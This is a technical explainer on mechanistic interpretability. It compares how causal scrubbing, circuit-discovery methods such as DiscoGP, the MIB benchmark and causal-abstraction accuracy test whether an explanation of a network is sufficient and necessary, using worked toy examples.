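h_scrubbed = PPᵀh(x′) + (I − PPᵀ)h(x″)

Here x′ is a random prompt with the same feature value as x, and x″ is any random prompt. A good score means that the subspace can carry the relevant information when the rest of the activation, its complement, carries none. As in denoising, this shows that the complement is not necessary at that site. The algorithm never removes the information in the subspace while leaving the complement intact, so it doesn't test whether the subspace is necessary.

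The same asymmetry applies to whole explanations. Leaving out a part the network uses usually lowers the score, but including an extra part doesn't. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) objects that causal scrubbing guarantees the sufficiency of an explanation but not its necessity, so an explanation in which the entire model is relevant to every behaviour would pass. For example, one of Redwood's baselines for the bracket classifier treats the network as a single node whose output represents whether the string is balanced, and it recovers 100% of the loss.

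A member of the Redwood team replied to Hubinger that they were experimenting with learning explanations by gradient descent, with two additions to the method. The first is a penalty that grows with the number of residual-stream dimensions the model uses according to the explanation. The second is an adversary that may add back parts labeled unimportant in the explanation, which fails if this has a sizable effect on the scrubbed network's predictions. The reply includes no formula or results, but small examples show what each addition can do.

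### A penalty on size

Suppose we score an explanation in the verb example by its scrubbed loss plus a penalty of λ for each unit it names, where a lower score is better. The penalty is 3λ for naming a, b and d, and 2λ for naming only a and b. Since d has no effect on the verb, any positive λ makes the score better without it. Naming the whole network gets the largest penalty.

An explanation containing only a has a total loss of 0.25 + λ, and an empty explanation has a total loss of 0.5. The best explanation contains both a and b if λ is below 0.25, and is empty if λ is above 0.25. In a larger network, a large enough penalty could likewise exclude weak but real parts of a mechanism.

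The penalty brings the test closer to a test of necessity because each part the hypothesis names must improve the score by more than the penalty for naming it. But this measures the part's value in a network whose other parts the algorithm has already scrambled, not the effect of removing that part from the intact network. Units a and b both stay in the hypothesis under a small penalty, although only the pair is necessary, not either unit by itself.

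In other networks, even the full set of units that the penalty selects may not be necessary for the behaviour. For example, a network might have one main unit and a backup that is inactive unless the main unit loses its signal, like an extreme version of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The backup is inactive on ordinary prompts, so replacing its value with one from another prompt has no effect. An explanation that includes only the main unit therefore recovers 100% of the loss and is as small as possible. But if a researcher removes the main unit, the backup takes over and the behaviour continues.

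### An adversary that restores parts

The adversary tests whether the explanation has left out something that matters. Redwood Research worried mainly that scrubbing can improve a network's performance by disabling a part that normally reduces it. Their example is the negative name mover heads in indirect object identification, which counteract the heads that copy a name. On prompts where copying is the right strategy, these negative heads only reduce performance. An explanation that omits them makes the copying heads look more effective, and this gain can hide the loss from another missing component. If the adversary restores the negative heads, performance drops and the omission becomes visible.

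The adversary can also detect the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is the third coordinate plus twice the second. Suppose x is 5 on the current prompt and 1 on the random one. The misleading direction, an equal mix of the first two coordinates, passes ordinary causal scrubbing because the scrubbed activation (3, 2, 1) gives the right output, 5. If the adversary also restores the first coordinate to its value on the current prompt, the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output falls to 1, so the direction fails the adversarial test.

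The explanation that names the third coordinate passes or fails depending on what the adversary may restore. It gives (1, 0, 5), and restoring either of the other coordinates leaves the output at 5. But restoring the mixed direction gives (3, 2, 5) and an output of 9, so an adversary that can choose any direction would reject this faithful explanation too. Redwood's reply mentions only "parts of the model", which could mean only coordinates or any direction.

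Even a strong adversary can only restore parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation names the whole network, there is nothing to restore, so the adversary has no effect. The adversary also fails to expose the silent backup, because restoring a silent unit changes nothing as long as the main unit works. An experimenter has to remove the main unit to discover that it is unnecessary.

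### Why not try to break the behaviour?

A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested such a test. The researcher would make swaps that should change the behaviour if the hypothesis is right, and check that it does change. One of the developers replied that this might be a good idea, but worried that it could push the model's activations too far outside their normal range. The test might then fail even if the hypothesis correctly described how the network works on ordinary inputs.

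In the verb example, replacing a's value on a plural prompt with its value on a singular prompt gives a = 0 and b = 1, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. An explanation of how the network normally works need not predict how it behaves with this combination. Causal scrubbing creates the same combination when it tests the hypothesis that only a matters, and the bracket experiments combined activations from as many as 51 inputs. Unfamiliar combinations are therefore a problem for both kinds of test.

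If the hypothesis is true, a permitted swap should leave performance unchanged. For a swap intended to break the behaviour, the researcher must also predict how the network responds to conflicting information. Causal abstraction, a closely related framework, gets such predictions by making the matching change in the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

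### False explanations that pass

An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing while misdescribing the part it names. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and colleagues, tests the method on small graphs whose workings are known. One graph takes two positive numbers, calculates the reciprocal of each and checks whether the first reciprocal is smaller. The hypothesis that it just checks whether the first number is larger had a scrubbed loss of zero, because the two calculations always give the same answer and so permit exactly the same swaps.

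Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, replied that this depends on how finely the researcher divides the computation. If the hypothesis describes each step of one sorting algorithm and the network uses another, the swaps at the intermediate steps should expose the mistake. If the hypothesis is only that part of the network sorts a list, any sorting algorithm will pass.

Two different features can also be indistinguishable on a dataset. If every prompt is either "The key to the cabinet" or "The keys to the cabinets", both nouns always have the same number, so scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. Near matches are also hard to tell apart. In the bracket experiments, the version without the check on the first bracket scored 88%, and the team noted that this score alone would not have revealed the missing check. Hubinger suggests using the model's entire training distribution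 for safety evaluations, but doubts that an average over it would rule out rare, serious failures.

Causal scrubbing can leave a hypothesis largely untested when a feature is too specific. Redwood Research allows a swap only between inputs with exactly equal feature values. If a unit encodes a continuous quantity, or a feature occurs in only one text in the dataset, there may be no other input to draw from.

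Errors can also cancel in the average. In another of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, the task is to add several numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1. The network adds them correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. When scrubbing replaces that number at random, the error is still 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 a quarter of the time. The average remains 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

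Scrubbing raises or lowers the loss on each prompt by an average of 1, so comparing losses prompt by prompt reveals the problem. Redwood preferred to compare average losses so that an explanation would not have to account for random noise in the network's answers. Shlegeris later suggested choosing the permitted set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. That would help here only if the researcher looked at individual predictions instead of the average loss. Within any group of interchangeable inputs, replacing 1 with −1 is as common as the reverse, so the average loss stays at 2.

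A false hypothesis can make the network look much better than it is. Redwood constructed a guessing game with equal numbers of easy and hard rounds. A correct answer earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, a wrong answer loses 1 or 20, and "I don't know" scores zero. A network that cannot work out the answer guesses in easy rounds, declines to answer in hard ones and averages 0.25 points. If the hypothesis is that the network answers hard rounds correctly, scrubbing replaces half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the network happened to guess the required answer. This selection of inputs raises the average to about 2.6 points. A researcher would notice such a large gain on its own, but a smaller one could offset a real gap elsewhere in the explanation.

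### After Redwood

Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after these experiments. In a later review of Redwood's post, Shlegeris says the negative results were the post's main contribution and helped persuade the team to stop. He thinks few people adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he believes they deserve. He now recommends judging research on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task.

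Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing with some success on very small models. A published explanation of modular addition had held up well in the commenter's own test, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Compute limits the method on larger networks, since the algorithm follows every path through the interpretation graph and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the graph's size. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits. ACDC requires only a dataset and a measure of the behaviour, not a detailed hypothesis.

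## How do circuit methods score faithfulness and completeness together?

Researchers often judge a circuit by two scores. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task, and completeness measures whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for that task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined both scores in *Interpretability in the Wild* for the circuit they found in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification. Their completeness score takes far too long to compute exactly, so some later researchers instead remove the circuit and check that the model fails at the task. This test is fast enough to use in training, but a circuit can pass it while leaving out a backup mechanism that the original score would detect.

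### Faithful but incomplete

The circuit has 26 attention heads, each at a particular token position. These head-position pairs make up 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. The circuit includes the name movers, heads that direct them to the right name, and heads that detect which name appears twice.

To test a circuit C, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it and run what remains. A knockout replaces a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. This removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps whatever the sentences have in common. F(C) is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit's heads work normally, and F(M) is the same quantity for the intact model M. The faithfulness gap is

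|F(M) − F(C)|

The intact model's average logit difference is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. The tests left all the MLPs intact, so this figure measures the performance of the 26 heads together with every MLP in the model. The gap is a difference between averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel, as in causal scrubbing.

A small faithfulness gap doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical sub-circuits that work like a and b in the max(a, b) network. Either one is perfectly faithful by itself, but the model uses both. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small cause the same problem. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so they added eight backup heads to the circuit.

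For comparison, they tested a smaller, "naive" circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads that counteract copying. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which they describe as comparable to the full circuit's.

### Completeness under further knockouts

To find missing parts, Wang and colleagues damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and compare the results. They call a circuit complete if the incompleteness score

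|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

is small for every subset K of the circuit. Here C ∖ K is the circuit without K, and M ∖ K is the full model without K. Suppose C contains only the first of the two identical sub-circuits, and let K be that whole sub-circuit. Then C ∖ K is empty and can't do the task, while M ∖ K still has the second sub-circuit and performs normally. The large score reveals the omission.

The 26 heads have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. Testing each one would require running both the damaged circuit and the damaged model on a whole set of prompts. Wang and colleagues instead tested each class of heads with a similar function, ten random subsets, and ten subsets from a greedy search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the score.

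The full circuit did well on the random subsets and the classes of heads. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09. With those heads removed, the gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences was as large as 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The true maximum could be higher, because a greedy search may miss the worst subset. The subsets it found usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common.

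The tests with random subsets and classes showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, since the damaged model did much better than the damaged circuit. Testing completeness therefore distinguished two circuits that looked equally good on faithfulness. But both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores under the greedy search.

The whole model would pass both criteria, as it does in causal scrubbing, so Wang and colleagues added a third, minimality. Every head v in the circuit must make a difference to at least one damaged version of it. That is, for some subset K that doesn't contain v,

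|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

must be large. Take a circuit that contains both identical sub-circuits. Removing a head from the first has no effect while the second works, but it destroys the behaviour once the second has gone. Minimality therefore allows redundant copies even though neither copy is necessary by itself. Every head in the real circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but 1% is only about 0.04.

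### Removing the whole circuit

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measures completeness by removing the circuit and testing the rest of the model, the complement, on the same task. If the circuit is complete, the complement's accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's first version, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), explains that the original completeness score is intractable and that approximating it with random subsets is unreliable.

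The simpler test is nearly a special case of the original one. When K is empty, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap. When K is the whole circuit, the score compares an empty circuit with the model with the circuit removed. An empty circuit should perform at chance, so a low score means that the complement does too. A researcher who measures faithfulness and removal has therefore checked two of the 67 million subsets, but hasn't tested how the circuit and the model compare when only part of the circuit is missing.

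Suppose, for example, that head s signals which name to copy, head n copies it, and a reserve head r copies it if n is missing. The model gives the right answer if s works and at least one of n and r works. The proposed circuit consists of s and n. In the table, 1 means the right answer and 0 means chance performance.

| Heads removed | Circuit | Full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
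| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| n | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s and n | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is faithful, and the model fails without it because the backup r needs the signal from s. But if only n is removed from both, the model still answers correctly and the circuit does not. Removing the whole circuit therefore reveals a backup only when the backup can do the task without any part of the circuit. The naive circuit may be a real example, since it includes the heads that steer the name movers but not the backup name movers.

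Failure after removal is also weak evidence of completeness if the circuit includes a component the model needs for almost every task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still performed well after they knocked out any single MLP except the first. A circuit that includes the first MLP could therefore pass the removal test no matter which other components it leaves out.

### DiscoGP

Yu and colleagues build the removal test into their method, DiscoGP, which uses gradient descent to search for a circuit that is faithful, complete and small. DiscoGP keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a mask for every weight and every edge between components, where 1 means keep and 0 means remove. Removing an edge deletes one component's output from the sum that another component receives. The researchers call the remaining weights and edges a sheaf, because others use "circuit" to mean several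 things.

Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so DiscoGP learns a number lᵢ for each mask and computes

sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply sᵢ changes. The mask is 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm treats the mask as if it were sᵢ when calculating gradients. With this choice of random term, the probability of keeping a weight or edge is exactly σ(lᵢ).

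The training loss has three parts:

L = L_fidelity + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse

- L_fidelity = −Σᵢ log p_m(ŷᵢ | xᵢ). For each prompt xᵢ, this is low if the sheaf gives a high probability to ŷᵢ, the intact model's answer.
- L_complete = −Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/A) log p_m̃(yⱼ | xᵢ). The complement m̃ contains everything the sheaf leaves out, and y₁ to y_A are the possible answers. This term is lowest when the complement gives them all the same probability.
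- L_sparse is the average of σ(lᵢ) over all weights plus its average over all edges. These averages are the expected shares of weights and edges in the sheaf.

The constants λ_c and λ_s set the relative importance of completeness and size.

The completeness loss is lowest when the complement gives every possible answer equal probability. With two possible answers, the loss is 0.69 per prompt if the complement splits its probability 50:50 and 1.20 if it splits it 90:10, whether the answer it favors is right or wrong. Removing Schiffman's agreement direction pushed performance well below chance, so the direction would score poorly on this loss if its complement were confident.

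The fidelity loss, on the other hand, falls as the sheaf gives the answer a higher probability, even if that probability exceeds the model's. If the intact model gives its answer a probability of 0.49, a sheaf that does the same has a loss of 0.71, while a sheaf that gives the answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. DiscoGP can therefore favour a sheaf that gives the answer a much higher probability than the model does, a difference that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness gap would penalise.

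The completeness loss helps with simple redundancy. In the earlier network that computes max(a, b), unit a is perfectly faithful when b is fixed at zero, so a loss with only fidelity and sparsity would keep only one of the two units. But if b alone makes the complement 99% confident in the right verb, the completeness loss is 2.31, compared with 0.69 after removing both units. Including b therefore lowers the total loss if λ_c × 1.61 exceeds the sparsity penalty for one more unit.

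Adding the reserve head r, by contrast, would only increase the sparsity loss, because the circuit of s and n already has the best possible fidelity and completeness losses. No positive λ_c and λ_s would make r worth including. The best circuit under the joint loss can therefore be incomplete by the original definition.

### Scores for the circuit and its complement

Yu and colleagues tested DiscoGP on GPT-2 Small with six kinds of grammatical agreement, indirect object identification, and 12 kinds of fact, such as capitals and native languages. They compared it with four other approaches. ACDC works backwards from the output and keeps each edge whose removal has a large enough effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates those effects from gradients. The other two learn masks, one for edges alone and one for weights alone. The table gives accuracy as a percentage for the circuit and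 its complement on three tasks, with removed parts set to zero. Chance accuracy is 50% for names and pronouns and close to 0% for facts.

| Method | Names: circuit | Names: complement | Pronoun number: circuit | Pronoun number: complement | Facts: circuit | Facts: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6 | 50.6 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| EAP | 58.3 | 55.2 | 95.3 | 56.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
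| Edge pruning | 100 | 49.9 | 87.9 | 39.3 | 90.4 | 0.7 |
| Weight pruning | 98.4 | 57.5 | 97.7 | 40.3 | 91.8 | 0.8 |
| DiscoGP | 100 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 93.1 | 0.6 |

DiscoGP's circuits are small, and they are the most accurate or tied for most accurate. Its sheaf for names keeps 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges. But the complement scores differ little between methods. ACDC's circuit for names performs at about chance, and so does the model with that circuit removed. In this test, the circuit is therefore necessary, even though ACDC has no completeness objective, but it is far from sufficient. Setting 2% or 3% of the edges to zero may be enough to break the behaviour. Yu and colleagues report no run of DiscoGP without its completeness loss, so it is unclear how much that loss contributes.

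The complement scores are especially uninformative for facts, because there are so many possible answers that almost any badly damaged model would score close to zero. The circuit scores for facts come from the training prompts, and performance on new prompts was often much lower. For questions about which country or region a city is the capital of, DiscoGP's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 57.7%. The mask probably fits some individual facts in addition to any general mechanism for recalling them.

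A slight preference for one pronoun could explain complement accuracies below 50% for pronoun number, so they don't necessarily mean that the complement carries misleading information. Accuracy depends only on which answer is more probable. A complement that always gives the wrong pronoun a probability of 51% and the right one 49% would have an accuracy of zero and almost the lowest possible completeness loss.

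ACDC's poor circuit scores also depend on the replacement value, because ACDC searches by patching but this comparison sets removed edges to zero. Yu and colleagues repeated the names test with average values instead of zeros, and DiscoGP scored 100% for the circuit and 45.8% for the complement. The published figures for ACDC are 51.6% and 41.4%. However, the first is identical to its zero-ablation result for names, and the second to its zero-ablation result for a different task, noun agreement. These figures may contain a copying error, so they are weak evidence that the replacement value makes no difference.

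The first version of the paper gives more direct evidence about the circuit for names. In each layer, Yu and colleagues removed the attention heads that an edge-only version of DiscoGP had selected, and did the same with ACDC's heads. Removing DiscoGP's heads lowered accuracy more in most layers, particularly the early ones. They conclude that earlier work overlooked essential components. However, the edge-only circuit also included every MLP, so its complement might fail mainly because the first MLP no longer works properly. The removal test can't rule this out.

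### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers now have a common benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, but it scores only faithfulness. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for locating circuits. A method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark tests circuits of several sizes. It measures the faithfulness of each circuit C as

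f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, M is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model. Two summary scores combine the results, with Cₖ standing for the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio is CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk. Higher is better.
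- The integrated circuit–model distance is CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk. Zero is best.

The benchmark approximates both integrals from a few circuit sizes. It counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges and a single neuron as a fraction of them, so that methods working at different levels of detail can be compared.

If no circuit outperforms the full model, CMD is 1 − CPR. The two scores provide different information only when leaving out negative components makes a circuit outperform the full model. Suppose the smaller half of a method's circuits have f = 1.5 and the larger half have f = 1. CPR is then 1.25 and CMD is 0.25. If the smaller half have f = 0.5 instead, CMD is still 0.25 but CPR falls to 0.75.

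*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. But even a CMD of zero doesn't show that a circuit is complete. In the max(a, b) network, circuits built from a ranking that puts a first and b last could be perfectly faithful once they include a, as long as the replacement value for b is zero. Testing circuits of different sizes gives results like F(C ∖ K), since a smaller circuit is a larger one with some parts removed. But the benchmark never removes the same parts from the full model, so it has no F(M ∖ K) to compare them with. It also doesn't remove the whole circuit and test the complement.

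CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding negative components. Such a method ranks them highly because they have large effects, so its small circuits include them and perform poorly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the metric for this reason.

*MIB* reports that the best methods for locating circuits in its original comparison either estimated each component's effect or optimised masks. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that uses both approaches, with effect estimates as the starting point for learning an edge mask. The entry then combines the result with the scores from three variants of EAP. Its developers report that it had the highest CPR and lowest CMD on the leaderboard. Faithfulness remains the standard in newer work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)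 uses the benchmark to test an attribution method called RelP on Llama 3.1, and reports only CMD.

### Pruning without a completeness loss

Several recent pruning methods also train on faithfulness and sparsity alone. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) learn a mask over the activations of a small transformer that performs ten operations on strings, such as copying and reversing. Their loss compares the circuit's output distribution with the full model's and adds a penalty for each activation the circuit keeps. The circuits scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for faithfulness on their own tasks.

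The method also recovered every neuron in four networks that the researchers had compiled from known programs, which shows that it can find the right circuit when the correct answer is known. But compiled networks probably don't contain backup heads like those that make GPT-2 Small difficult to explain, so they are an easy test of completeness. Mondorf and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee completeness and suggest adding a completeness term to the loss in future work.

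Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for whole blocks, attention heads and individual neurons at the same time. Each mask mixes a component's activation from a clean prompt with its activation from a corrupted one:

h = m·h_clean + (1 − m)·h_corrupted

The loss rewards a match with the full model's output distribution, a sufficient margin between the right and wrong answers, and a small circuit. No term measures how the model performs with the circuit removed. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the method removed half of the MLP blocks and 76.4% of the attention heads while keeping an accuracy of 95.8%.

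Their comparison also shows how much depends on the definition of faithfulness. They measured the following results for three mask-learning methods on the same task. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the full model's, and zero means no difference.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | 95.2% | 3.62 | 0.169 |
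| DiscoGP | 93.1% | 8.75 | 6.687 |
| Haider and colleagues | 95.8% | 5.01 | 0.466 |

The three circuits have about the same accuracy. But DiscoGP's logit difference is more than twice the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the intact model on similar prompts, as expected when the fidelity loss rewards confidence. DiscoGP's KL divergence is also far higher than the 0.020 that Yu and colleagues reported, probably because they compared only the probabilities of the possible answers, not those of the whole vocabulary. A circuit can choose correctly between two names while giving every other word a very different probability than the intact model does.

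Haider and colleagues raise another concern about training masks with zeros or averages as the replacement values. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that pruning may find a new way to do the task instead of the one the model normally uses. Faithfulness alone can't detect this. A removal test could, because the model should still work without a subnetwork it doesn't normally use, as long as the removal doesn't also break something the model needs for other reasons.

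*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) sets out the same combination of fidelity, completeness and sparsity as DiscoGP's joint loss. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) credits DiscoGP with the best reported performance among circuit-finding methods, but its own subject is the overlap between separately discovered circuits.

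## Does causal-abstraction accuracy require both conditions?

Causal-abstraction accuracy requires that a subspace control a behaviour, but not that the behaviour fail without it. To measure it, researchers write a simple algorithm for the task and propose that a subspace holds one of the algorithm's variables. They change the subspace in the network and the variable in the algorithm, and count how often the two outputs agree. A subspace can score 100% even if the network still gives the right answer when that subspace is set to zero, because another part of the network may hold a second copy of the variable.

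### Two variables and four pairs

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each number it computes. An algorithm such as "find the subject's number, then pick the verb" is also a causal model. The algorithm is the high-level model and the network is the low-level model.

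An alignment between the algorithm and the network gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a map that translates the group's values into the variable's values. Low-level variables that match nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group. Naming the groups matters because two models can agree under every intervention without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

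Researchers can patch a variable in the algorithm just as they patch an activation in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these matching interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If the base and source inputs are the same, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy.

Adding a second variable to the verb example shows what IIA requires. Prompts now start with "Today" or "Yesterday", so the network must output "is", "are", "was" or "were". The algorithm computes the subject's number N and the tense T, and combines them. Suppose the activation at one site has two coordinates, n and t, where n is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and t is 1 for the past and −1 for the present. Later layers make the verb plural if n is positive and past tense if t is positive.

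The claim to test is that some part of this activation holds N. The table compares the number direction, a direction tilted 30° from it towards the tense direction, the whole activation, and a patch that does nothing.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Number direction | Tilted direction | Whole activation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today the key | Today the keys | are | are | are | are | is |
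| Today the key | Yesterday the keys | are | are | were | were | is |
| Today the key | Yesterday the key | is | is | is | was | is |
| Yesterday the keys | Today the keys | were | were | were | are | were |
| IIA | | | 100% | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The output should change in the first two pairs, so the subspace must transfer the subject's number. The output should stay the same in the last two, so the subspace must not transfer the tense. The tilted direction carries some tense information but still passes the last two pairs. It fails only in the second pair, where number and tense both differ and their effects along the direction add up. Patching that pair gives an activation of about (1.37, 0.37), which produces a plural verb in the past tense.

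Doing nothing scores higher than copying the whole activation, but only because the output should stay the same for half of these pairs. Geiger and colleagues define IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher chooses. If every pair were like the first, copying the whole activation would score 100% and the test would not detect side effects. Some published tests have this form. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that learned directions often change the output more than the whole state does, using tasks where the expected answer is always the correct answer for the source input.

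### How the search works

The coordinates n and t need not be individual neurons. If the number direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the tense direction is (0.8, −0.6), each neuron carries some of both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right axes as follows:

1. The researcher picks a site, a high-level variable and the number of dimensions k to give it.
2. DAS starts with an orthogonal matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying an activation by Qᵀ gives its coordinates along those directions.
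3. The network runs on a base and a source input, and DAS replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base activation with the source's.
4. Multiplying by Q turns the result back into an ordinary activation, and the network finishes its run.
5. The algorithm runs on the same two inputs with the matching intervention, and its output becomes the label.
6. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(label), where p is the probability the patched network gives the label. Gradient descent adjusts Q to lower this loss and leaves the network's weights alone.

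Steps 2 to 4 amount to patching the subspace spanned by the first k columns of Q.

In the table's second pair, the base activation is (−1.4, −0.2) and the source activation is (1.4, 0.2). With the right Q, their rotated coordinates are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first rotated coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1), which rotates back to (−0.2, 1.4), and the network outputs "are". Copying a single neuron doesn't work. Copying the first also changes the tense and gives "were", while copying the second changes too little and leaves the output as "is".

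A trained network shows the same contrast. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that the researchers who introduced DAS could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but could after rotating a hidden layer.

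When an algorithm has several variables, DAS can give each one its own columns and patch them from different sources in the same run. In Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network for hierarchical equality, each of the four objects is one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. That allows 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The algorithm matches this network exactly. In larger models, researchers can only sample the combinations.

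The DAS loss depends only on outputs after a transfer. It has no counterpart to DiscoGP's completeness term, which rewards a circuit if the rest of the model can't do the task.

### A second copy of the variable

Suppose the network holds two copies of the subject's number, a and b, each 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A later layer computes 2a + b, and the network outputs a plural verb if the result is positive. All the prompts are in the present tense.

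| Run | a | b | 2a + b | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, intact | 1 | 1 | 3 | are |
| Plural, a from a singular source | −1 | 1 | −1 | is |
| Singular, a from a plural source | 1 | −1 | 1 | are |
| Plural, a set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |
| Singular, a set to zero | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |

Patching a always gives the verb the algorithm predicts, so its IIA is 100%. Setting a to zero never changes the verb, so by that test a isn't necessary. When a patch makes the copies differ, a determines the verb because it has twice the weight of b. When a is set to zero, b alone is enough to produce the original verb.

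IIA misses this because of how an alignment is defined. If a represents N, then b is in the leftover group, and Geiger and colleagues define the matching high-level intervention only for interventions on the other groups. A researcher therefore never has to change b or check what it can do alone. Putting both copies in the group for N would also give an IIA of 100%, so the score is no basis for preferring this larger group, even though removing it would leave the network with no information about number.

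IIA detects some kinds of redundancy. In the earlier max(a, b) network, unit a fails on every pair with a plural base and a singular source, because b still encodes the plural. A subspace can pass in both directions only if it overrides any number information in the rest of the network. If it passes on every pair, Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency is 1 for the contrast between singular and plural, because the output changes with the coordinate in both directions on every prompt.

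A perfect IIA score guarantees that the model will fail under one kind of ablation. If a researcher replaces a with its value from a random prompt, the verb matches that prompt and is wrong half the time. This ablation is also an interchange intervention with a random source, so perfect IIA implies necessity if removing a means replacing it with its value from a random prompt, but not if it means setting it to zero.

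### Isolation is not necessity

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests patches on attributes such as the language of a city. Its Cause score measures how often a patch changes the targeted attribute as predicted, and its Isolate score measures how often the patch leaves other attributes unchanged. The benchmark averages the two scores. A multi-task version of DAS trains on both objectives together, so a subspace that transfers unrelated information gets a higher loss.

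This rules out solutions that would pass a test of transfer alone, but it doesn't test removal. For example, suppose we add the tense coordinate t to the network with two copies of the number, and every source differs from its base in both number and tense. Cause is the share of runs in which the verb takes the source's number, and Isolate is the share in which it keeps the base's tense. The last column shows how often the verb has the right number after a researcher sets the part to zero.

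| Part | Cause | Isolate | Average | Right number after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| b | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| a and b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| a, b and t | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A subspace is isolated if it holds nothing except the variable, and necessary if what is outside it is not enough to produce the behaviour. Unit a is isolated but unnecessary, while the whole activation is necessary but not isolated. The average also doesn't show which requirement a part fails. Unit b transfers nothing and the whole activation transfers everything, yet both average 50%.

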